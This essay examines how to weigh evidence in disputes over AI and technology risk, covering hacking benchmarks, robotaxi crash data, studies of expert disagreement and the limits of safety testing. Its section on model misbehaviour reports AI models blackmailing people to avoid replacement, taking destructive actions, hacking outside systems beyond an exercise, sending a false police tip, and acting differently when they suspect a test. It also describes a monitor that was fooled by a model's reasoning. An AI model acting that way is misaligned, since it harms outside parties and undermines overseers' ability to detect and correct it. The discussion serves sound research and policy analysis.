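VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3 percent. That is close to the rate for all flaws, so attackers do not seem more likely to exploit flaws found with AI. But the figure is based on how defenders found the flaws, so it cannot show how often attackers use AI.

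Finding a software flaw protects users only once someone fixes it, and fixes are harder to count than findings. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had announced more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, of which 126, or about 0.5%, had become published entries in the standard public list of flaws. This figure doesn't measure how many flaws were fixed, because maintainers can repair software before anyone publishes an entry. Some of the findings may also have been too recent to have entries yet.

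A policymaker deciding how widely to release such a model needs to know how much it would change the damage from attacks, given how fast defenders make repairs. People who cite the benchmarks assume that success in tests carries over to well-defended targets. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But as Quinn reported, AISI could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

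People who cite the exploitation figures assume that past attacks are a guide to what attackers would do with better tools. That assumption is weak for early 2026, because Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the general public. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) tries to measure how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of attacks by people who misused its models. This is a direct attempt to estimate marginal risk, but nobody can observe the same attacker working without AI, and the report covers only cases that Anthropic noticed.

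Two studies would help. Researchers could give an older and a newer model the same budget and code, then count the real flaws each finds. They could also follow a random sample of those flaws for a year after reporting them, recording when maintainers fix each one and whether attackers exploit it first.

### Misbehavior by models

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic placed models in a simulated company where they read emails suggesting that someone planned to replace them. Many resorted to blackmail. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96 percent of tested scenarios. The lowest rate Fortune (2025) gives is 79 percent, for DeepSeek-R1.

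These figures measure propensity in a situation that researchers built to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic itself called a harsher variant, in which a model could let an executive die, "extremely contrived". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) also questioned what deliberately constructed scenarios can prove, and whether companies' incentives affect them, in response to a later experiment in which Claude defied a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive to report a safety problem. The lead researcher answered that the findings still show serious gaps in control and accountability.

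Both points are reasonable. A constructed test can show that a model is willing to do something under some conditions, which is worth knowing before millions of people use it. In a follow-up to the blackmail study, Anthropic describes its case studies as "concrete anchor points" for threats that are otherwise abstract. But a test cannot show how often those conditions arise. The relation between propensity and incidence is

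incidence = Σ (share of uses in situation *i*) × (propensity in situation *i*),

where the sum covers every kind of situation in which people use the model. If a model misbehaves 80 percent of the time in a situation that makes up one job in 10,000, that situation contributes 8 cases per 100,000 jobs. If companies start giving the model ten times as many jobs of that kind, incidence rises tenfold even though the model has not changed.

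Monitoring of actual output gives much lower figures than constructed tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, reports destructive actions at a rate of 18 to 25 percent in one set of tests. It also reports that, in monitoring, the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its responses. The two figures cover different kinds of misbehavior, but they could both be correct even if they covered the same kind. A model that misbehaved in 20 percent of test-like situations would have an overall rate of 0.01 percent if such situations arose in one response in 2,000.

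A low rate per response can also look more reassuring than it should, because a single job may involve hundreds of responses. At a million responses a day, 0.01 percent is 100 cases a day. How serious that is depends on what the cases are, since working around a download limit does much less harm than deleting a company's records.

The denominator made an even larger difference in a set of incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. During hacking exercises, Claude models attacked real systems because a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six test runs. It later found a fourth incident involving one run. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Counting each run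 as one record, the rate is about one in 23,500 for the six runs in the first search, and one in 69 million for all seven runs in the last.

Neither rate measures how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use. The larger set includes training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking, and the models in the incidents ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public products. The right denominator for propensity would be the number of runs in which a model had a hacking task and an open connection that its instructions said was closed. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring what they would do on real systems.

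In a separate case, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, again without the model's usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected outside people and organizations. The harm was real, but the rate describes one exercise under unusual conditions.

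Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) provides another kind of evidence. It describes examples in four categories, including models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites and models that got around limits on access to data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal impact. These examples prove that unintended actions happen, but they can't show how common such actions are without the number of comparable tasks.

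Constructed tests can also understate danger. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misconduct as severe as the hacking incidents, because none had put the model in an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. Monitoring can understate danger too, because its rates count only the misconduct that the monitor recognizes. When Anthropic ran some of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, they missed it because they relied on the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

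A company or regulator needs to know the expected number of harmful actions in real deployment, sorted by severity, with the planned safeguards running. Estimating this number from a constructed test requires assuming that real situations resemble the test and knowing how common they are. Estimating it from monitoring requires assuming that the monitor catches most cases and that people will keep using the model for similar work. Independent researchers could check both estimates by drawing a random sample of real tasks, removing private details, and replaying them in a sealed environment, some unchanged and some with an added temptation. They could also plant known violations in the logs to measure what share the monitor catches.

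### Driverless cars

The dispute over driverless cars has far more data from actual use. In September 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo announced that over about 271 million miles, its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 percent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, against about 1,025 for human drivers.

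In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on November 5. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, while Waymo emphasized that the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

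A car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone isn't counted as an injury crash, even though it could have hit a road worker, so Waymo's point about collisions doesn't address the DMV's concern. The DMV's finding doesn't refute the crash record either, because it concerns three cars in one closure and the record covers 271 million miles.

Other measures of the crash record also favor Waymo's cars over human drivers, though by very different margins. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles but only 35 percent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's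 *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo itself claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes, as Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports.

None of them is strong evidence about safety in construction closures, because an average weights each situation by the miles driven in it. Suppose closures make up one mile in 1,000, and human drivers are equally likely to crash on any mile. If the cars had 82 percent fewer crashes than humans outside closures but ten times as many in them, the overall reduction would still be 81 percent. A serious weakness in rare situations could therefore barely change the average.

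Freeways may also be underrepresented, since Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Errors may also come in clusters. If one person misreads a barrier, the next driver may still stop, but cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, as three apparently did on Highway 101.

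The DMV's case lacks a human baseline. People drive into closed lanes too, and the incidents alone cannot show whether Waymo's cars do so more often. A regulator deciding about freeways needs to compare Waymo's expected injuries per freeway mile with those of human drivers on the same roads, including in closures and around emergency vehicles. Waymo's supporters assume that its average carries over to those situations, while the DMV assumes that intrusions without injuries are a sign of injuries to come. The DMV's assumption is plausible, but someone could check it.

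One way would be to place cameras at a random sample of freeway closures and count how many vehicles of each kind pass and how many drive in. This requires driverless cars on freeways. While the ban lasts, Waymo could run them with safety drivers ready to take over, or build realistic closures on a test track. In the meantime, California's decision is compatible with both sets of figures. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the cars were still running on city streets after the ban.

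### The four disputes compared

| | Biological misuse | Hacking | Misbehavior by models | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure that raises concern | Models score 48 to 61%, above experts | Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of trend | Misconduct in 79% to 96% of blackmail tests | Three cars entered one construction closure |
| What it measures | Capability: answering questions | Capability: mainly exploiting known flaws in tests | Propensity in a constructed situation | Conduct in a rare situation |
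| Figure that reassures | 5.2% of novices succeeded with AI, 6.6% without | Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws | Model got around restrictions in under 0.01% of responses | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| What it measures | Marginal effect of mid-2025 models on laboratory work | Exploited flaws as a share of a fast-growing total | Incidence, as far as the monitor detects it | Average over about 271 million miles |
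| Quantity a policymaker needs | Additional serious attempts that would succeed | Change in damage from attacks after wider release | Harmful actions in deployment, by severity | Injuries per freeway mile, compared with human drivers |
| Bridging assumption | Good answers get a novice through real work | Test results carry over to defended systems, and past attacks predict future ones | Test situations resemble real ones, and monitors catch most cases | The average holds on freeways, or intrusions predict injuries |
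| Study that could test it | Larger trial with current models and some trained participants | Equal-budget comparison of models, then a year of tracking fixes and attacks | Replay of sampled real tasks, with planted violations to test monitors | Count of intrusions per closure passed, for both kinds of driver |

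## Sorting a disagreement into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values

The bridging assumptions in those four disputes are of different kinds. For example, the assumption that a monitor catches most misconduct is about present fact, while the assumption that past attacks are a guide to future ones is a forecast. An adjudicator needs to know which kind a dispute rests on before deciding whether to commission a study, wait for events, agree on a term or hand the question to whoever has authority over it. In 2026, two research teams published methods for finding this out. One team breaks arguments into premises and looks for where opponents' premises conflict. The other calculates how much of the spread in numerical forecasts comes from each source of disagreement.

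### Breaking arguments into premises

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) applied the first method to nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast features long interviews, and its guests include many AI researchers and technology executives.

Language models first summarized what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. From each summary, models extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises that the argument needed. They labeled each premise as a present fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value, and recorded how the premises fitted together. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their work and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances.

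Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic. If one person could consistently hold both conclusions, the models set the pair aside. Otherwise, the models searched for premises that could not both be true and labeled each conflict by type.

The last step was to find the *root disagreements*, the ones that do not depend on any other. This step used the models to test whether settling one disagreement would make another disappear. Suppose Rao and Lind disagree about whether criminals will use the new software tool, and therefore about whether hospitals will suffer more break-ins. Settling the first question would settle the second, so only the first is a root.

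### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One pair is the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun concluded that people overstate AI's catastrophic risks, and that developers can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concluded that controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is effectively impossible in the long run, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

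The models identified seven clashes, of which three were roots:

- *Forecast*: LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, which would give developers time to add safeguards. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves.
- *Causal*: LeCun thinks people could use well-behaved AI systems against rogue ones. Yampolskiy holds that existential risks allow no second chance.
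- *Factual*: LeCun says that countermeasures have always followed new technologies. Yampolskiy's answer is again that there is no second chance.

The other four disagreements all depended on the forecast. One was over whether AI is better compared to LeCun's jet engine, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement, or to Yampolskiy's perpetual motion machine, which nobody can build.

This simplifies the dispute, since anyone studying it could concentrate on three questions instead of seven. But the three roots are not fully distinct. The same premise of Yampolskiy's appears in both the causal and the factual root, so these two may be one disagreement about whether people could recover from a failure. The premise is also close to a definition, because an existential catastrophe is usually defined as one that humanity cannot recover from. Whether an AI failure would be that bad remains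 open. The two forecasts in the first root may be compatible, since systems could improve gradually and still end up modifying themselves.

The analysis also contains no values. Koçak and colleagues point out that both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, but that doesn't settle how large a chance of it to accept. Somebody could agree with Yampolskiy that nobody can guarantee permanent safety and with LeCun that the risk is manageable, which is roughly how most people think about flying. Part of their disagreement may therefore be about how much safety is enough, and neither argument, as the models extracted it, has a premise about that.

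### Existential risk, jobs and companionship

Koçak and colleagues compared three debates: whether AI threatens human survival, how it will affect jobs, and how AI companions will affect human relationships. The figures in parentheses below are the shares expected if clashes followed only the mix of premises in the two arguments.

| | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
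| Pairs compared | 9,182 | 2,358 | 1,030 |
| Pairs with incompatible conclusions | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Causal roots | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast roots | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual roots | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative roots | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% of all clashes, roots or not (25.6%) |

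On existential risk, causal claims and forecasts make up two thirds of the roots of disagreement but less than 40 percent of the premises. Guests cited many facts but disagreed about relatively few of them. On jobs, nearly half of the roots are forecasts. Optimists expect AI to create new work as earlier technologies did, while many pessimists expect that pattern to end because AI can also do cognitive work.

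Values and definitions played a larger part in the companionship debate. In one pair, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, argued that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest the measured reductions, but he preferred real human contact and doubted that an artificial partner could provide the same good. Another study of loneliness would not settle their disagreement. But the evidence for a general pattern is weak. Values made up 7.8 percentage points more of the clashes than expected (95 percent interval −4.8 to 20.6), and definitions 3.7 points more, with an interval that also includes zero. The debate supplied only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions.

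### How far to trust these percentages

One podcaster chose the guests, so the figures describe those guests' public arguments, not the views of AI experts in general. The 9,182 pairs on existential risk also make the evidence look larger than it is, because they come from fewer than 200 conclusions, each used many times. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this repetition when calculating their intervals.

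Two doctoral students checked the models' work on 30 summaries. In November 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 extracted arguments. After the researchers improved the process, both students accepted 196 of 200 arguments from the same summaries without reservation. That is good evidence that the models can extract an argument from a summary. But other models had written the summaries, and the students did not check the later steps, in which models decided which premises clashed, what kind of clash each was and which were roots. The percentages in the table depend on those steps.

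Values are also the easiest premises to miss. Guests left 42.5 percent of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 9 percent of their factual ones, so the models had to infer many of the evaluative premises. Koçak and colleagues respond that their method does recover unstated values. They add that in a separate project, opposing experts who worked together for months also traced disagreement about AI risk mainly to forecasts and causes. The second point is stronger because those experts could explain their own views.

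The labels can be disputed. "AI companions replace human relationships" reads like a causal claim, but its truth depends partly on what counts as a relationship. Koçak and colleagues also admit that their scheme has no separate category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence. One guest might dismiss every estimate of the chance of extinction as guesswork, while another thinks a rough estimate is better than none. When the models gave such a dispute an unusable label, the researchers classified it as evaluative. This affected very few cases, but someone else could reasonably have classified them as factual.

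Most of these conclusions are about how dangerous AI is, and values are likely to matter more when people discuss what to do about it. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. Two of their four root disagreements are causal: whether the gains will be widely shared, and whether displaced workers will recover without new policies. The other two are about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent help for those it harms. So the low share of value disagreements over existential risk doesn't mean regulators could leave values out of a decision about it.

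### Splitting the spread of forecasts

The second method uses numbers instead of labels and relies on the *law of total variance*. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, and is calculated as their average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose one economist thinks growth next year will be either 1 or 3 percent, with equal chances, and another thinks it will be either 3 or 5 percent. The first economist's mean is 2 and the second's is 4. Each economist's possible outcomes lie 1 point from their own mean, so the variance *within* each person is 1. The two means lie 1 point from the overall mean of 3, so the variance *between* people is also 1. Putting all four outcomes together (1, 3, 3 and 5) gives a variance of (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2, which is the sum of the two. Half of the spread is uncertainty that each economist admits to, and half is disagreement. In general,

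Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | I)] + Var(E[Y | I]),

where Y is the outcome, I is a forecaster picked at random, and E stands for an average.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, apply the rule more than once, splitting the variance first by scenario for the speed of AI progress and then splitting each part by forecaster. This separates disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about what a given amount of progress would do to the economy.

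They illustrate this with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40 percent chance, and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it does not. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent and 2.4 percent. About 78 percent of the total variance comes from each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and 8 percent from uncertainty about growth within a scenario. Disagreement about how likely each scenario is accounts for 11 percent, and disagreement about growth within a scenario for only 3 percent, so the two forecasters disagree mostly about AI rather than economics.

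### What economists disagree about

The real forecasts show the opposite. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed five groups: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers (usually combined with the company group as "AI experts"), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

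On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 38.6, 47.4 and 14.0 percent. Respondents also forecast economic outcomes for 2030 and 2050, overall and under each scenario. The median economist expected annual growth of 2.5 percent up to 2030, or 3.3 percent if AI progress is rapid.

For the main outcomes, respondents gave low, middle and high estimates, so Karger and colleagues could calculate variances. The results below include labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

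| Share of total variance | Uncertainty within each person, given a scenario | Disagreement, given a scenario | Uncertainty within each person about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists: growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Economists: growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Economists: participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
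| Economists: wealth inequality, 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| AI experts: participation, 2050 | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

For growth up to 2030, differences between scenarios account for only 5.2 percent of the variance, the sum of the last two columns. Most of the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. An adjudicator who saw only the economists' middle estimates could easily mistake shared uncertainty for disagreement. Nearly all of the actual disagreement is about what AI would do to the economy. Disagreement grows over the longer period, especially about work. In the AI experts' forecasts of participation in 2050, it accounts for more of the variance than individual uncertainty does.

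Economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress was. A quarter gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they expected similar growth in each scenario. The median forecast was 2.0 percent growth in the slow scenario and 2.6 percent in the moderate one. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 6.7 to 20 percent would add only about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to forecast growth.

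### Cunningham's opposing view

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he wrote, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Cunningham compared published forecasts, which had AI adding between 0.07 and 30 percentage points to annual growth. Daron Acemoglu, whose forecast is near the low end, estimated that AI would affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled full automation within 20 years and got growth of about 18 percent a year. These different assumptions about AI could explain much of the difference between the growth forecasts.

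But Acemoglu's 4.6 percent is partly an economic estimate. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could affect (20 percent) by the share of those that firms could profitably automate within ten years (23 percent). Forecasters also seem to disagree about what a given amount of automation would do. In Cunningham's summary of a model from Epoch AI, growth reaches 12 percent a year once AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. Acemoglu predicted a total productivity gain of at most 0.71 percent over ten years, and scaling that up in proportion from 4.6 to 40 percent of tasks gives about 6 percent over the decade. The gap is wide, though the comparison is crude because Acemoglu's method is not meant for changes that large.

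Cunningham could be right, and so could Karger and colleagues, because they describe different populations. Cunningham describes a set of published models, some of which predict explosive growth. Karger and colleagues describe a sample of economists whose median forecast was 3.3 percent even with rapid progress, and they accept that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme views in the AI industry. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) instead traces the published range to three assumptions, each of which leads to predictions that people can already test.

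### How the scenarios affect the result

The split also depends on how researchers divide the possibilities into scenarios. With only one scenario, all disagreement would count as economic, but if there were hundreds of detailed scenarios, much of it would count as disagreement about which scenario will happen.

Karger and colleagues had low and high estimates only for the rapid scenario and for the future overall, so they combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario. Disagreement about which of those two is more likely therefore counts as disagreement *within* a scenario. That probably matters little for growth up to 2030. The two median forecasts differ by about half a point, so separating them would probably move only a percent or two of the total variance, far less than the 16.1 percent in question.

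The rapid scenario raises a harder problem because it has no upper limit. One economist may picture AI that barely qualifies, while another pictures AI that is far more capable. If they forecast different growth, the method counts a disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because respondents' written explanations suggest they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways. The problem is probably worse for the 2050 forecasts, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030, and two people who accept the same scenario can still disagree about the next 20 years of progress.

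The researchers also had to leave out the answers of between 11 and 21 percent of economists, depending on the question, because their estimates for the rapid scenario did not fit with their overall ones. This can happen when somebody gives rapid progress a high probability but reports a narrow overall range. Leaving them out may have removed some of the economists for whom the choice of scenario mattered most.

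### Economists, the public and a job guarantee

Karger and colleagues also asked respondents whether they supported six policies. Similar shares of economists (71.8 percent) and the public (78.5 percent) supported retraining displaced workers. The two groups differed most over guaranteeing a federal job paying at least $15 an hour to any adult who wants one, which 13.7 percent of economists and 57.1 percent of the public supported. Among economists, 37.4 percent supported a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, compared with 47.9 percent of the public.

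Different economic forecasts do not easily explain why the public supports a job guarantee more than economists do. The public's median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.4 percent, close to the economists' 2.5. The public also expected slightly higher labor force participation, at 62 percent against the economists' 61. If worry about jobs were the reason for supporting a guarantee, economists should have supported it more. They also expected it to raise participation more than any of the other policies, yet 56.8 percent opposed it, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

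Different values could explain the disagreement between the two groups. Economists may care more about efficiency, for example, and the public more about security. But the groups may also differ in their forecasts and causal beliefs, because growth and participation are only two of the effects of a job guarantee. Economists may expect it to cost more than planned, draw workers away from private employers or create jobs with little useful work, and the public may not. Some members of the public may also expect to need such a job themselves, which is a difference in circumstances more than in principles.

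Researchers could test for a difference in values by describing the results of a job guarantee in detail, including its cost, who pays and how many people find work. They would then ask economists and the public whether they would support the policy, assuming the description is accurate. If economists' support stayed far below the public's, values or personal interests would be a likely explanation. If the gap mostly closed, the two groups had probably been disagreeing about what the policy would do.

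## Questions that science can state but cannot answer

A survey could test whether economists and the public differ in values, but some factual questions have no practical test, or none at all. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called these questions "trans-scientific" because people can ask them of science but science cannot answer them. He had in mind a bitter dispute over low doses of radiation, in which neither side would admit that nobody could resolve the question.

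### Weinberg's three kinds of question

Some questions are trans-scientific because the experiment would be too large. One of Weinberg's examples is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimate it by listing the chains of component failures that could cause an accident and combining their probabilities. Weinberg distrusted the results because they were so small, around one in 10 million per reactor per year, and because nobody could prove that the list was complete. A direct check might mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even that would be too short, because at the estimated rate the chance of seeing no accident would be 37 percent.

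Other questions are about subjects that vary too much to predict. Every hydrogen atom is like every other, but people differ and can change their minds. Social scientists can sometimes predict how large groups will behave on average, but governments often need to know what one person will do, as President Kennedy did when he had to guess Khrushchev's next move in the Cuban missile crisis.

Weinberg's remaining category is questions of value. His examples are about science itself, such as which fields deserve the most money. He thought research could not answer these questions because they are about what is worth having.

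He wanted scientists to settle what they could by their usual methods. Where the facts were out of reach, he wanted opposing experts to face cross-examination at a formal hearing, and he left questions of value to politics. He thought a scientist's main duty in such a debate was to make clear where science ends.

### Checking the 8 billion mice

Weinberg gives the example of an experiment to detect the effect of low-dose radiation on mutation in mice. At high doses, about 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate. The yearly dose that standard-setting bodies then accepted for people was about 150 millirems, or roughly 0.15 roentgens. If the effect is proportional to the dose, that yearly dose would raise the mutation rate by 0.15/30, or half of 1 percent. Weinberg wrote that detecting such a small increase directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95 percent confidence level,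 or 195 million at the 60 percent level.

He did not show his working, but a standard calculation comes close. It needs the natural mutation rate, *p*. Bateman, in *Significance of specific-locus germ-cell mutations in mice*, gives 39 mutants among 688,921 untreated mice, in a test that covers seven genes. Suppose researchers irradiate *n* mice and leave another *n* alone, and let *e* be the proportional increase, here 0.005. The expected difference between the two rates is *ep*, and its standard error is about √(2*p*/*n*). For the difference to equal *z* standard errors,

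n = 2z² / (e²p).

At the one-sided 95 percent level, *z* is 1.645, which gives 3.8 billion mice in each group, or 7.6 billion in all. At the 60 percent level, *z* is 0.253 and the total is about 180 million. Both totals are close to Weinberg's figures.

If anything, his number is too low. With 8 billion mice, the experiment would miss a real effect about half the time, because chance would push the observed difference below the threshold. An 80 percent chance of detecting the effect would require more than 17 billion mice.

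The numbers are so large because *e* is squared in the formula. An effect one tenth the size needs 100 times as many mice. A higher dose produces a larger effect, so it needs fewer. Weinberg calculated that about 10 million mice would be enough at 5 rems, roughly what a woman might receive over her child-bearing years. But that experiment assumes that a dose received all at once does the same harm as one spread over decades.

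Scientists still had some evidence without a direct test. Weinberg mentions experiments suggesting that the effect of X-rays grows with the square of the dose, which would make low doses much less harmful than a proportional rule implies. He calls these results suggestive because they too relied on extrapolation from high doses. Some answers to a trans-scientific question can therefore be better supported than others.

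### Three million clean trials

Rare failures raise the same difficulty in a simpler form. Suppose that each use of a system fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* uses all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

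*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons when *n* is above 30. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can rule out only a death rate above 3 percent. Drug safety specialists apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. This is because 3/*n* is a ceiling, not an estimate. If the side effect doesn't appear in a trial with 300 patients, the ceiling is 1 percent, even if the drug never causes it.

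Bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million.

Some machines have to be far more reliable than that. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs along the way does not help enough. Extrapolating from one program's record, Butler and Finelli calculated that its testers would need to remove 23 bugs, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

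They found one exception, a system that handles few inputs in normal use but can be tested quickly. If it receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, the wait falls to about 16 months.

### Why the bound fails for AI

AI models are closer to that exception, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Anthropic's search for hacking incidents covered about 481 million records, so 3 million trials are quite feasible. The harder problem is that the rule applies only if the system doesn't change and the trials are independent and resemble real use.

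A clean record describes the version of the model that produced it. If the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or rewrites its instructions, the failure rate may change, and the count of trials without a failure has to start again unless somebody can justify including the old ones. The rate can also change if people start using the same model for different work.

AI trials are often dependent too. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 scenarios and runs each one 3,000 times. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, those 3 million runs amount to only 1,000 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3 in 1,000.

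Published results can leave it unclear how many independent trials they rest on. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits selected reports by AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts allowed at each. Neither count can be treated as a number of independent trials. A reported rate of 0 percent with no denominator is even less informative, since 4,000 failures in a million runs would also round to 0 percent. The audit covered too few documents to establish how common such reporting is.

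If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, running more tests cannot show how often it misbehaves in real use. Even three million clean runs would put an upper bound only on its rate of misbehavior in tests. Tests may also overstate the real rate, because a model that recognizes a simulation may behave worse in it, as two of Anthropic's models may have done.

Reviewers also have to notice the failures. If they catch only half, a clean record supports a bound of 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tells reviewers to describe observable behavior, such as "modified the wrong file", and not to force a finding where a session contains no failure. These rules make counts more consistent, but reviewers still can't count a failure that leaves no visible trace.

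More elaborate statistics have the same problem. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) gives upper bounds on the chance that an AI agent completes a multi-step task within a set number of attempts. The bounds hold only under assumptions about how the task works and how results carry over to other settings, and audits do not test those assumptions.

The rule is still useful to an adjudicator because it gives the best case. A run of 500 tests without a failure cannot by itself support a claim of one failure in a million, however well the tests are designed.

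### The extinction question

The probability that AI will cause human extinction cannot be measured by counting, because there is only one humanity and nobody would be left to record the event. But some parts of the question are more open to evidence than others. A letter replying to Weinberg in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, criticized him for mixing questions that science could never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet.

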